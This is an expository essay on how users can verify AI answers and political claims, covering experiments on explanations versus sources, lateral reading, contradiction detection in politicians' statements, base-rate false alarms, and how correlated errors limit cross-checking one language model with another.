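To help users check an answer, a designer can give them the whole source, the relevant parts of it, or an explanation. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the three in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They showed 162 people fifteen answers that an AI system had drawn from three articles about threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers had replaced an average of 30 per cent of the answers with plausible false ones, and participants had to mark each answer right or wrong.

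One group could read the full article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer.

| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Judged correctly | Answers accepted | Over-reliance (estimate) | Under-reliance (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
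| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

The last two columns follow from the two before them if exactly 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. Let e be the share of wrong answers that people accept and u the share of right answers that they reject. Then

accepted = 0.7 × (1 − u) + 0.3 × e

judged correctly = 0.7 × (1 − u) + 0.3 × (1 − e).

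Subtracting the first line from the second leaves 0.3 × (1 − 2e). For the explanation group this difference is 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so e is about 0.6.

The differences in overall accuracy between the groups could be due to chance, but the groups made different kinds of mistakes. People given an explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers and hardly ever rejected a right one. People given paragraphs caught the most errors but also rejected the most right answers. Irons and colleagues consider the paragraphs a good compromise for simple facts. For lists and summaries, people given the full article were significantly more accurate than people given an explanation.

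The ranking could change with a more accurate machine. If only 5 per cent of its answers were wrong and people kept accepting and rejecting at the same rates, those with an explanation would misjudge about 5 per cent of answers, those with the article 10 per cent and those with the paragraphs 16 per cent. But people who accepted every answer unread would also be wrong 5 per cent of the time, so the explanation would not have made anyone more accurate.

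The explanations in this experiment were also unusually one-sided. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the false ones. It sometimes pointed out the error anyway. Explanations from a model without that instruction might mislead fewer people.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, had already offered a reason why explanations disappoint. They argued that an explanation helps someone decide whether to take a machine's advice only to the extent that it lets her verify the advice. An account of how the machine reasoned does not do this by itself, even if it is true and easy to follow. When a program draws a route out of a maze, anyone can check the route by tracing it. But if a program predicts that a borrower will default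 and lists the factors it weighed, a bank clerk who reads the list still cannot tell whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld thought that most decisions are more like the loan than the maze, so they expected little from explanations of any kind.

In maze experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when they made the AI's answer to a difficult maze easier to check. People were also more willing to make the effort when more money was at stake.

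One reply is that an explanation can give a user reason to doubt an answer without letting her verify it. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's explanations made people more likely to accept its answers, right or wrong. But people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the answer came with sources. A contradiction does not prove that the answer is false. Fok and Weld could call noticing one a weak form of verification, but the more broadly they define verification, the less their theory rules out.

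Irons and colleagues point to another option, an explanation that gives the case for and against a claim. Earlier research suggests that such explanations reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. Explanations also have uses that Fok and Weld's argument does not address. A borrower refused a loan may want the list of factors so that he can contest one, and an engineer may learn from the same list that the program relies on something irrelevant.

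The timing of the machine's answer may matter too. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to work on the task before seeing the machine's answer, though this took more effort. For *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a system for food scientists that shows the evidence before the answer. Six researchers tried it, too few to measure a benefit. They traced some discrepancies back to the evidence and used their own knowledge of food science to notice facts missing from the database, but they had no way to notice a missing fact that they did not already know.

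### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers have a method that needs no special software. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched ten historians, ten fact-checkers and 25 students judge unfamiliar websites. One task was to compare two respectable-looking sites. One belonged to the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main US professional body for children's doctors, and the other to the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that had broken away from it.

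The historians and students mostly stayed on each site and studied its layout, its references and what it said about itself. The fact-checkers soon left the site and opened new tabs to read what others said about the organisation. Every fact-checker judged the Academy's site more reliable, while many of the historians and most of the students did not. Wineburg and McGrew called the fact-checkers' method lateral reading. It works because the owner of a site controls what appears on it but not what other people write about it. In Goldman's terms, the fact-checkers relied on third parties' appraisals instead of trying to judge the arguments themselves.

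Lateral reading does not carry over directly to chatbots. A reader who looks up what others say about ChatGPT will learn only its track record. She can apply lateral reading to the pages the chatbot cites, or search for the claim. *Using AI and Other Sources for Information Verification* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a conference paper by Inbal Klein-Avraham and Ayelet Baram-Tsabari that divides the skill of working with several documents into judging their content, judging their sources and comparing the documents with one another. A chatbot that merges several documents into one paragraph makes the last two harder, unless it shows which document each statement came from.

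Searching for the claim did not help much in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. People who opened more web pages did not get more questions right, unless the pages were AI tools. This is partly because, for each question, the researchers used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. They asked, for example, which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins did so in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of elephants became more famous, and many pages wrongly call elephants the first. Participants could easily find pages that confirmed the wrong answer. On such questions, a web search is not an independent check. It should work better when a chatbot has invented something that appears nowhere else.

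People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but they did no better on the questions where they consulted those tools more than usual. Their higher accuracy may come from some other difference between them and the others.

Yazan and colleagues also cite five earlier experiments in which searching online made people 18 to 22 per cent more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true. This is compatible with Wineburg and McGrew's findings, because the fact-checkers they studied were good at choosing which search results to believe, and most people who search have not learned to do that. In Yazan and colleagues' own study, participants who knew more about chatbots did not check more often than the rest, but they were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they found.

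### Checking a claim about a benefit

An imaginary carer in England in May 2025 earns 200 pounds a week and spends 40 hours a week looking after her father, who receives a disability benefit. She asks a chatbot whether she can claim Carer's Allowance, which at that time paid 83.30 pounds a week to people who cared for someone on such a benefit for at least 35 hours and earned no more than 196 pounds. The chatbot replies that she can't, because she earns more than the limit of 151 pounds, and links to a charity's website. That was the limit until the government raised it in April 2025.

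1. **She decides whether to check.** The answer is fluent and the figure looks reasonable. If she checks only answers that look odd, she will stop here and lose about 4,300 pounds a year.
2. **She opens the link.** It might be dead or lead only to the charity's home page, but in this case it works.
3. **She looks for the passage that supports the answer.** The charity has not updated its page, which still gives the limit as 151 pounds. If she stops now, she has confirmed that the chatbot reported its source correctly, and she still believes something false.
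4. **She looks elsewhere.** An old forum post or a search engine's automatic summary may repeat the figure of 151. The government's own page gives 196.
5. **She applies the rule to herself.** Her 200 pounds is more than 196, so the chatbot seems to have been right after all, for the wrong reason. But the rule counts earnings after certain deductions, including half of any pension contributions. She pays 10 pounds a week into a pension, so only 195 pounds counts, and she qualifies.
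6. **She looks for what the answer left out.** If her father receives an extra payment for severe disability, he will usually lose it when she starts to receive Carer's Allowance. The chatbot did not mention this, so she has no statement to trace. She might learn it by reading the whole of the government's page, or from an adviser who knows the rules.

She has to get through the first five steps to discover that she qualifies. If she had a 90 per cent chance of success at each step, independent of the others, she would get through all five 59 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). She could skip two steps by going straight to the government's page, but she would still have to decide to check and apply the rule correctly.

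If the chatbot had wrongly told her that she qualified, she would probably have applied, and an official would have examined her claim. If she never applies because it told her she doesn't qualify, no official will examine her case.

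## Can a machine catch a politician's contradictions?

The carer could discover the chatbot's mistake only by finding the right rule elsewhere, but a voter who wants to know whether a minister has contradicted herself seems to need only the minister's own words. In the early 1990s some people hoped that intelligent systems would check for such contradictions on behalf of ordinary citizens. A voter would feed in a politician's speeches and learn which statements could not all be true, without having to know any economics or trust a newspaper.

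Researchers of the time disagreed about how much such a system could ever understand. For *Speaking Minds*, Baumgartner and Payr (1995) interviewed twenty cognitive scientists, including Weizenbaum. According to Richard Cooper's review in Times Higher Education, the interviewer pursued three main issues. Two concern whether a machine that converses well really thinks or understands. The third is that people draw on vast background knowledge in even the simplest dealings with the world, and a computer would have to store all of it and find the right piece when needed. A program that looks for contradictions in speeches faces this third problem immediately.

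### From speeches to formulas

To test a politician, an expert system of that period would have had to turn her sentences into logical formulas, add background knowledge in the same form, and search for a contradiction. Suppose a minister says in March that no household will pay more tax, and in June that the duty on petrol will rise. The system would then contain four lines:

1. No household will pay more tax. (March)
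2. Petrol duty will rise. (June)
3. If petrol duty rises, every household that buys petrol will pay more tax.
4. The Smiths are a household that buys petrol.

In logical notation the first line is ∀h ¬MoreTax(h), which means that no household h pays more tax. The program combines lines until it derives both a formula and its negation. Here lines 2, 3 and 4 give MoreTax(Smith), and line 1 gives ¬MoreTax(Smith). Without lines 3 and 4 the program would find no contradiction, because no formula would link petrol to households.

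If the program finds a contradiction, it can print the lines it used as a certificate. If it finds none, the user learns much less, because the relevant background may be missing or the search may not have finished. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every set of formulas of this kind, whether the set is consistent.

The third line can also be false. The Smiths may drive less, or the government may cut another tax by the same amount. A human listener allows for this without thinking, but a programmer has to write it down. According to Processed World's *Mind Games*, a critique from the period, expert systems worked on highly technical subjects such as locomotive faults, "clearly isolated from the ambiguities of the social world". Douglas Lenat tried to supply the missing common sense by building a system called Cyc. He had worked on it for nearly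 40 years when he discussed it in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*.

### What a contradiction proves

A contradiction proves that at least one of the statements is false, but not which one. The false statement may be a background assumption, in which case the minister has done nothing wrong. Even if the background assumptions are correct, a voter can't work out by logic alone whether to disbelieve what the minister said in March or in June.

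A contradiction between two statements limits how far a voter can believe both. If they cannot both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1, so a voter who thought each was 80 per cent likely has to lower at least one estimate. If three statements cannot all be true, their probabilities add up to at most 2, and each could still be two-thirds likely. For n statements the limit is n − 1, so if it takes a hundred statements to produce a contradiction, each could still be 99 per cent likely.

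Some political contradictions need more than two statements. Suppose a minister promises that spending will rise, that taxes will not rise, and that the deficit will not rise. The deficit is spending minus taxes, so

change in deficit = change in spending − change in taxes.

If spending goes up and taxes do not, the right-hand side is positive and the deficit must rise. The three promises therefore cannot all be kept, but any two can. The table starts from spending of 100, taxes of 90 and a deficit of 10, and gives an outcome for each pair of promises.

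| Promises kept | Spending | Taxes | Deficit | Promise broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending rises, taxes do not | 105 | 90 | 15 | The deficit will not rise |
| Spending rises, the deficit does not | 105 | 95 | 10 | Taxes will not rise |
| Neither taxes nor the deficit rises | 100 | 90 | 10 | Spending will rise |

A program that compared the minister's statements two at a time would miss this. It could compare them three at a time, but 1,000 statements form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples.

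The contradiction also depends on reading "taxes" as the money the government collects. A minister who says taxes will not rise usually means tax rates. If the economy grows, the same rates bring in more money, and she may be able to keep all three promises. Whoever translates the speech into formulas has to choose between these readings, and that choice determines whether the machine finds a contradiction.

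Consistency is also a poor test of honesty. Suppose crime has doubled. A minister who says every month that it has halved is perfectly consistent, while one who says so once and corrects herself a month later has contradicted herself. A voter who judged politicians only by consistency would prefer the first minister, and politicians who knew this would have a reason not to correct their mistakes.

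### Changed minds, vague words and jokes

The German Greens used to reject arms deliveries to war zones, but after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 their leader defended sending arms there. *Misleading through Inconsistency* (Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber, 2025) gives this as an example of political inconsistency. It isn't strictly a contradiction, because "the party opposed such deliveries in 2021" and "the party supported them in 2022" can both be true. A program looking for contradictions would report the change only if it ignored the dates, although many voters would like to know about it.

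One solution is to report changes of position separately from falsehoods. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact does this with a rating called the Flip-O-Meter. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), which tested language models on PolitiFact's archive, left out 298 Flip-O-Meter items because they do not rate whether a claim is true.

Circumstances can also change while the politician's opinions stay the same. Someone who promised tax cuts before a pandemic may think, along with most of her voters, that the promise had an unspoken condition. Sagimbayeva and colleagues avoid both difficulties by assuming that the same person made the two statements on the same day. This makes the test cleaner, but the statements a voter most wants to compare are often years apart.

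Vague words cause false alarms even within a single day. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) describes a language model that labelled two statements about a change to China's constitution as conflicting. One cited polls in which a "sizable portion" of the public was sceptical or opposed, and the other cited a newspaper article reporting that most people were in favour. Both statements would be true if 40 per cent of people were against the change and 60 per cent were for it.

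Lotfi Zadeh, another scientist interviewed in *Speaking Minds* ("The Albatross of Classical Logic"), invented fuzzy logic for vague words such as "high". In fuzzy logic, a statement such as "taxes are high" can be true to a degree, say 0.7, instead of just true or false. A program that uses degrees of truth can report that two statements conflict slightly, but somebody still has to decide how much conflict a politician should have to answer for.

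The meaning of other sentences depends on their context. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* gives the example "Mark Carney is prime minister", which is true only in Canada, and mentions a researcher who trains her model to ask the user for more information in such cases. Irony is harder to detect because it often depends on tone of voice. If a minister jokes that her party has always dreamed of taxing bicycles, a program reading the transcript may mistake the joke for a new policy. She may also repeat her opponent's view to attack it, and a program that loses track of whose view it is will attribute it to her.

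### Listening for lies

Some developers tried to avoid analysing meaning altogether. David Skillicorn, a computer scientist at Queen's University in Canada, wrote an algorithm to measure "spin", by which he meant speakers presenting themselves or their content in a way that may not reflect what they know to be true. According to Truthdig's *Software Scans for Spin in Speeches*, the algorithm rated a speech higher in spin if it had more "we" and less "I", few phrases that qualified a general statement, more action verbs such as "go", and more negative words such as "enemy". Skillicorn ran it on 150 speeches from the 2008 US election.

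Such a program needs no knowledge of economics, but it works only if its word counts are related to honesty. Michael Braun and Lyn Van Swol tested the general idea on about 570 politicians' statements that PolitiFact had rated, about half of them as lies. Braun says in the Illinois News Bureau's *Is it possible to detect when a politician is lying?* that they found no reliable signs of lying in the choice of words. The setting, such as a debate or a newspaper article, affected the wording far more than deception did. Liars did use more words than people telling the truth, which Braun and Van Swol called the Pinocchio effect.

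This is good evidence against judging a single statement by its pronouns, though it isn't a direct test of Skillicorn's program, which scored whole speeches. The "lies" in the sample may also have included honest mistakes. A member of the Czech fact-checking group Demagog.cz explains in Radio Prague International's *Demagog.cz and the art of political fact-checking* that a "false" rating can just mean the politician used statistics from five years ago. If some of Braun and Van Swol's "liars" believed what they said, their words would show no signs of deception, which would make any real signs harder to find. Even if the signs exist, a speechwriter who knows what the program counts can change "we" to "I" in a few minutes.

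Sellers of voice analysis made bolder claims. In November 2011 Herman Cain, a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, denied at a news conference making sexual advances to a woman. A private investigator told CBS Atlanta that his $15,000 software showed Cain was not lying and had a 95 per cent success rate. Language Log's *Speech-based "lie detection"?* identified the product and quoted a 2009 double-blind test of it.

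In that test, 24 men and 24 women with strong views on some issue had to contradict those views forcefully, believing that their peers would hear them. The software detected lies and stress at about chance level, with hit rates between 42 and 56 per cent and false alarm rates between 40 and 65 per cent. Its operators included two instructors from the manufacturer, so lack of training probably doesn't explain the results.

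A reader of Language Log suggested an honest way to reach 95 per cent accuracy. If you write "truth" on a piece of paper and ask people simple questions, such as their names, the paper will be right at least that often, because most people tell the truth most of the time.

### Borrowing a fact-checker's verdict

The *Washington Post* took a different approach with a program called Truth Teller. In August 2011, the paper's national political editor, Steven Ginsberg, went to a small rally for the presidential candidate Michele Bachmann in Indianola, Iowa. By his account in Poynter (2013), she talked for about 45 minutes and said many things that he knew were untrue, and nobody else there knew. He told WNYC Studios that he wanted to get the truth to people "at the moment that they need it".

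Truth Teller, which began with a $50,000 grant from the Knight Foundation, was meant to turn a speech into text and compare it with a database of claims that people had already checked. It did not reason about the speech. In *The Truth Teller*, Raeburn thought the demonstrations showed that the program needed much more work. He wondered what would happen when a politician sounded certain but the evidence was unclear, and whether the program could display "I don't know".

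A program like this can mistranscribe a sentence or match it to the wrong fact-check. Squash, a later system from the Reporters' Lab at Duke University, made both mistakes. When the former governor of Iowa spoke of the powerful storm that had swept through the state, the speech-recognition software produced "Armpit sweat through". Squash often found the right fact-check for Donald Trump's statements about China and the border wall, but some of its other matches were bizarre.

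Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) explains how the British fact-checking charity tried to solve the matching problem. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The closer two arrows are in direction, the more similar their sentences should be in meaning. Full Fact found that this method often mixed up people or places, so a claim about one could match a claim about another. Its developers added software that recognises names and parts of speech, and trained another program to estimate how likely two sentences are to make the same claim.

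A program that looks for similar sentences may well pair "taxes will rise" with "taxes will not rise", because they share nearly all their words, but it needs another step to detect the contradiction.

Other tools help fact-checkers decide what to examine. ClaimBuster, which Chengkai Li and colleagues developed at the University of Texas at Arlington, scores sentences by how worth checking they are. "I love Ohio" should get a low score and a claim about unemployment in Ohio a high one. The Spanish site Newtral built Claim Hunter, which in 2022 was scanning the Twitter accounts of 400 politicians for factual statements. Newtral's head of technology told a panel, according to PolitiFact, that the program saved 90 per cent of the time spent monitoring politicians. That is Newtral's own figure, and it does not measure how many claims the program missed.

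Full Fact processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday, and more than 40 fact-checking organisations use its tools. It asks a language model whether two claims mean essentially the same thing, because the answer is in the text, but never whether a claim is true, because that depends on knowledge of the world. Some contradictions can be found from the text alone, such as "all my donors are British" and "one of my donors is not British". Others require outside knowledge. The March and June statements about tax, for example, conflict only when combined with a rule about petrol.

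Language models are much more useful for checking political claims when they have fact-checkers' verdicts to draw on. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* concludes that current models perform well with a curated database of fact-checks, but urges ordinary people to be cautious about using commercial chatbots to check claims without one. A politician's newest claim is unlikely to be in any such database. RealTiCheck, a tool from the University of California San Diego, is meant to check new claims by searching news sources that the user selects. Homeland Security News Wire's *New AI-powered Tool Aims to Support Professional Fact-Checkers* reports that RealTiCheck's developers tested it on 174 claims less than a day old and had seven professional fact-checkers review the verdicts. One of the developers stressed that the tool reports whether sources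 support a claim, and does not call it true or false.

### Teaching machines to compare statements

Language researchers were also studying contradictions, mostly outside politics. *Finding Contradictions in Text*, by Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Anna Rafferty and Christopher Manning (2008), counts two passages as contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to both be true. This is looser than the logical definition but closer to how people use the word. The paper also argues that a program must first establish whether both passages describe the same event. "The minister arrived at noon" and "the minister arrived at six" conflict only if they refer to the same arrival.

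Language models do not need hand-written rules about petrol and households, because they learn much of this background from their training text. But they can still get simple arithmetic wrong. In an example from *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, the 1916 New York Giants went 27 baseball games without a loss, including a tie, according to one text, and had 26 straight wins with a tie in between, according to another. A model called this a conflict, although 26 wins and one tie make 27 games.

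Sagimbayeva and colleagues tested models on politics, using 698 pairs of short statements. Most came from German and Swiss websites that help voters compare parties, and the researchers and language models wrote or adapted others. At least five people judged each pair. The test distinguishes three kinds of inconsistency:

- **Surface contradiction.** The words alone are enough to see the conflict, as in "we support the yellow party" and "we never want to collaborate with the yellow party".
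- **Factual inconsistency.** The conflict depends on knowledge of the world. An example is a promise of extensive social benefits together with a promise to lower all taxes.
- **Indirect inconsistency.** Two statements pull in opposite directions on some value, as when a party votes for stricter data privacy but is also working on precisely targeted advertising.

The researchers' example of a factual inconsistency is the deficit puzzle without one of its statements. They acknowledge that the two promises are compatible because a government can borrow the money. A politician accused of inconsistency on this basis could fairly reply that nobody had asked her about borrowing.

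The judges often disagreed. Their agreement scored about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. In about 16 per cent of the pairs, two or more labels tied for first place and the researchers chose one at random. Some judges who accidentally saw the same pair twice changed their label, usually from one kind of inconsistency to another.

The researchers took the majority's answer as correct and scored how well a model, or a single human judge, could predict it. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.633 at telling inconsistent pairs from the rest, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.619 and single humans scored 0.617. Simulated new panels of judges scored 0.786, which is roughly the best score to expect when people disagree so much. The models were about as good as one educated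 person at predicting what most of a small panel would say. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the judges' disagreement about what counts as inconsistent limits how well any model can score.

People were slightly better than either model at recognising surface contradictions (0.418, compared with 0.388 for Llama and 0.328 for GPT-4 Turbo). A logician would accept these as contradictions, and a politician would find them the hardest to explain away.

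### Five thousand false alarms

In that test, 484 of the 698 pairs (69 per cent) were inconsistent. The researchers had selected the pairs to include many inconsistent ones, after finding that real examples were rare and slow to collect by hand. When a program reads a politician's whole record, almost none of the pairs it compares will conflict.

Suppose the record contains 1,000 statements, and 50 of the 499,500 pairs are real contradictions. A detector finds 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the other pairs. It then raises

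0.90 × 50 = 45 true alarms

and

0.01 × 499,450 ≈ 4,995 false ones.

Fewer than one in a hundred of the detector's alarms points to a real contradiction. A reporter who spent two minutes on each alarm would need 168 hours to check them all. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 pairs of consistent statements.

The same detector would look excellent in a test. If T is the number of true alarms, F the number of false alarms, M the number of missed contradictions and R the number of pairs it rightly leaves alone, the Matthews coefficient is

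(T × R − F × M) ÷ √((T + F)(T + M)(R + F)(R + M)).

This detector would score about 0.85 on a test where 69 per cent of pairs are inconsistent, far above the models and the people in the experiment, but about 0.09 on the politician's record.

Sagimbayeva and colleagues suggest comparing only statements on the same topic. If the 1,000 statements divide evenly into 20 topics, only 24,500 pairs remain. If all 50 contradictions fall within a topic, the detector still raises 45 true alarms but only about 245 false ones. This is probably too hopeful. Statements on the same topic resemble each other more, so the detector may raise false alarms on them more often, and at a rate of 5 per cent it would raise over 1,200. It would also miss any contradiction between a promise about hospital spending and a pledge about tax, because the filter would put them in separate topics.

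The developer can also rank the alarms by the program's confidence score and show a reporter only the top hundred. This works if the real contradictions score highest, which has to be tested on a record with few of them. A second program could also review the alarms, but how much that helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

Published error rates are much worse than those in the example. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested models on documents, some of which contained a sentence that contradicted the rest. In one set-up, GPT-4o caught 78.7 per cent of the self-contradictory documents and wrongly flagged 29.7 per cent of the others. Llama 3.2 caught 61.2 per cent and wrongly flagged 33.9 per cent. If 20 speeches in 1,000 contradicted themselves and GPT-4o did equally well on them, it would flag about 16 of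 the 20, along with 291 that did not contradict themselves. Both are older models, and a speech may be easier or harder to check than the test documents.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) tested several combinations of models and instructions on ten privacy policies in which nobody had planted contradictions. The combinations reported 120 contradictions, of which 18, or 15 per cent, were real when the researchers checked by hand. None of the 18 was found by every combination, so a user who relied on one combination could have missed contradictions that another found. PolicyLint, an older specialised tool, reported five contradictions in the same policies, all false.

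A program that flags possible contradictions may be good enough for a journalist even if only 15 per cent of them are real. If she reads 120 flagged pairs of sentences in an afternoon and finds 18 real contradictions, she has used her time well, and nobody outside the office sees the other 102. If the program sends its alarms straight to voters, they see those 102 as well, as false accusations. A voter could dismiss many of them if she had both quotations, their dates and enough of the surrounding text, but she would have to read them as carefully as the journalist does.

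### Searching the whole record

In February 2026 two American organisations, Open the Books and Citizen Portal AI, announced a tool on the scale needed to fulfil the hope of the early 1990s. Open the Books tracks government spending, and Citizen Portal AI had indexed more than a million hours of remarks by public officials. According to Open the Books' *BIG NEWS*, citizens will be able to compare what politicians say with what they do and spend. The announcement gives no error rate. Kaminsky (2026), in *The Watchdogs Who Are Building a ‘Moneyball’ for Politics*, describes Open the Books as right-leaning and reports that the founders hope the tool will be nonpartisan.

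Such a tool could be unfair even if it were built with good intentions, because the number of pairs it compares grows roughly with the square of the number of statements. If the detector in the example read 10,000 statements by one senator and 1,000 by another, it would raise about 500,000 false alarms against the first and 5,000 against the second. The first senator would seem a hundred times as inconsistent after making only ten times as many statements. To compare the two fairly, researchers would at least have to divide each senator's alarms by the number of pairs and have people check a random sample from each senator. Sagimbayeva and colleagues also warn that parties might use such systems to harass their opponents.

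Comparing words with deeds can be easier if somebody first draws up a short list of promises. JournalismAI's *Full Fact* describes the charity's Government Tracker, which uses generative AI to follow about 300 pledges by the Labour government elected in Britain in 2024. Each pledge has to be compared with what the government has done, not with everything else its ministers have said. CalMatters' *Get a weekly report on your California lawmakers* describes a simpler service, which emails citizens a record of how their state legislators voted, how much they spoke and who gave them money, and leaves the comparison to the reader.

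Voters may not care about the result. Sagimbayeva and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to overlook a politician's inconsistency if they like her current policy. A voter who agrees with a minister's latest position on taxes may be glad she changed her mind.

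## Using one machine to check another

A voter who doesn't want to read through a list of flagged quotations could paste them into a second chatbot and ask whether the first was right. For most people no check is easier, but it doesn't seem to solve her problem. She asked the first chatbot because she could not judge the matter herself, and she is no better able to judge the answer of a second or a third.

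As with Goldman's experts, agreement between two machines is still evidence that their answer is right if they tend to make mistakes on different questions, and a citizen doesn't have to know which machine is better.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose two machines answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, then on average, out of 100 questions, both are right on 81 (0.9 × 0.9 × 100), both are wrong on one (0.1 × 0.1 × 100), and they disagree on the other 18. When they agree, they are wrong on one question in 82, or about 1.2 per cent of the time.

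Now suppose the second machine is wrong in 60 per cent of the cases where the first is. Both are then wrong on six questions in 100. Each also makes four errors that the other does not, so they disagree on eight questions and are both right on 86. Of the 92 answers they share, six are wrong, or 6.5 per cent. With one machine the voter would have been wrong 10 per cent of the time, so the second has helped her much less than she might think.

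If s is the share of the first machine's errors that the second repeats, their shared answer is wrong with a probability of

0.1 × s ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × s).

When s is 1, the second machine is effectively a copy of the first, so the result is 10 per cent, the same as if she had asked only one machine.

Disagreement is useful too, although it doesn't tell her which machine is wrong. If the machines' errors are independent, the second machine contradicts nine of the first machine's ten errors, but in the other case it contradicts only four. She has to settle these disagreements some other way, along with an equal number in which the second machine is wrong.

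Adding more machines doesn't help catch mistakes that all of them make. If every machine gives the same wrong answers to five questions out of 100, comparing the answers of a hundred machines won't reveal those five errors.

### How often machines share their mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models to multiple-choice questions. Each question in one set of 14,042 had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. On another set, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

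This 60 per cent is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is different from the 60 per cent in the example above. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. Part of the overlap may also come from the questions, because people who write tests try to make some wrong options tempting.

Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A voter who consults the two best chatbots she can find may therefore have chosen two that make unusually similar mistakes.

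*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) is closer to what the voter needs to know. It tested models on choosing the better of two answers and measured the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if two models always err on the same questions. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. The average was 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anybody can download.

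For two machines that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09 × the correlation. The measured correlations would then have these effects:

| How the errors are related | Second machine wrong when the first is | They disagree | Shared answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 18% | 1.2% |
| Correlation of 0.07 | 16% | 17% | 2.0% |
| Correlation of 0.42 | 48% | 10% | 5.3% |
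| The example above | 60% | 8% | 6.5% |
| Second machine a copy of the first | 100% | 0% | 10% |

The leading models were more accurate than the open-weight ones on this test, so a user may have to choose between an accurate checker and an independent one. If the second machine is wrong 25 per cent of the time but its errors are independent of the first's, the answers they agree on are wrong 3.6 per cent of the time, compared with 5.3 per cent for two leading models. But the two machines disagree on 30 questions in 100, and the user has to look into all of them.

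A vote among many models has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right on more than 99 per cent of questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the paper's questions, but a user who doesn't know Colombian law can't tell which one.

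The link is even closer in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unlikely event surprises every forecaster. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

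### Asking the same machine again

A user with only one machine can test whether it contradicts itself. She asks the same question in several separate conversations, so that the chatbot can't repeat an earlier reply, and compares the answers. A language model chooses its words partly at random, favoring those that its training makes likely. An answer that appeared many times in the training text tends to come up each time, but when the model is inventing a detail, several details may be about equally likely, and the answers vary.

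Suppose she asks what year the minister first voted on petrol duty, and gets the answers 2009, 2011, 2011, 2014 and 2016. At most two can be right, so she knows that at least three are wrong, even though she doesn't know the true year.

Researchers have automated this test. One method, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing. Its simplest version adds up −p × log<sub>2</sub> p over the groups, where p is the share of the answers in each group. Five identical answers score 0 and five different ones score 2.32. The five answers about the minister fall into groups with shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives a score of 1.92.

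Repeating a question can expose a wrong answer, but it is not an independent check and can't catch an error that the machine makes every time. The carer's chatbot gave an out-of-date earnings limit of 151 pounds, which old web pages still repeated. It might well have given the same figure ten times out of ten.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well a model's consistency predicts its accuracy on hard questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course put each of their questions to a model 50 times, producing 265,000 answers. On science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time for 77 per cent of the questions. Its most frequent answer was right 52 per cent of the time on those questions and 48 per cent of the time overall, so a user would have learned very little from the repetition.

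Consistency was a better guide for some other models and tests, and consistent answers were right more often than inconsistent ones in all twelve combinations that Ding examined. GPT-4.1 is also an old model. In a smaller test of newer Claude models, highly consistent answers were wrong 36 per cent of the time for Opus 4.7 and 20 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. The questions were extremely hard, and the answer key may have been wrong for a few, so these rates don't apply to everyday use.

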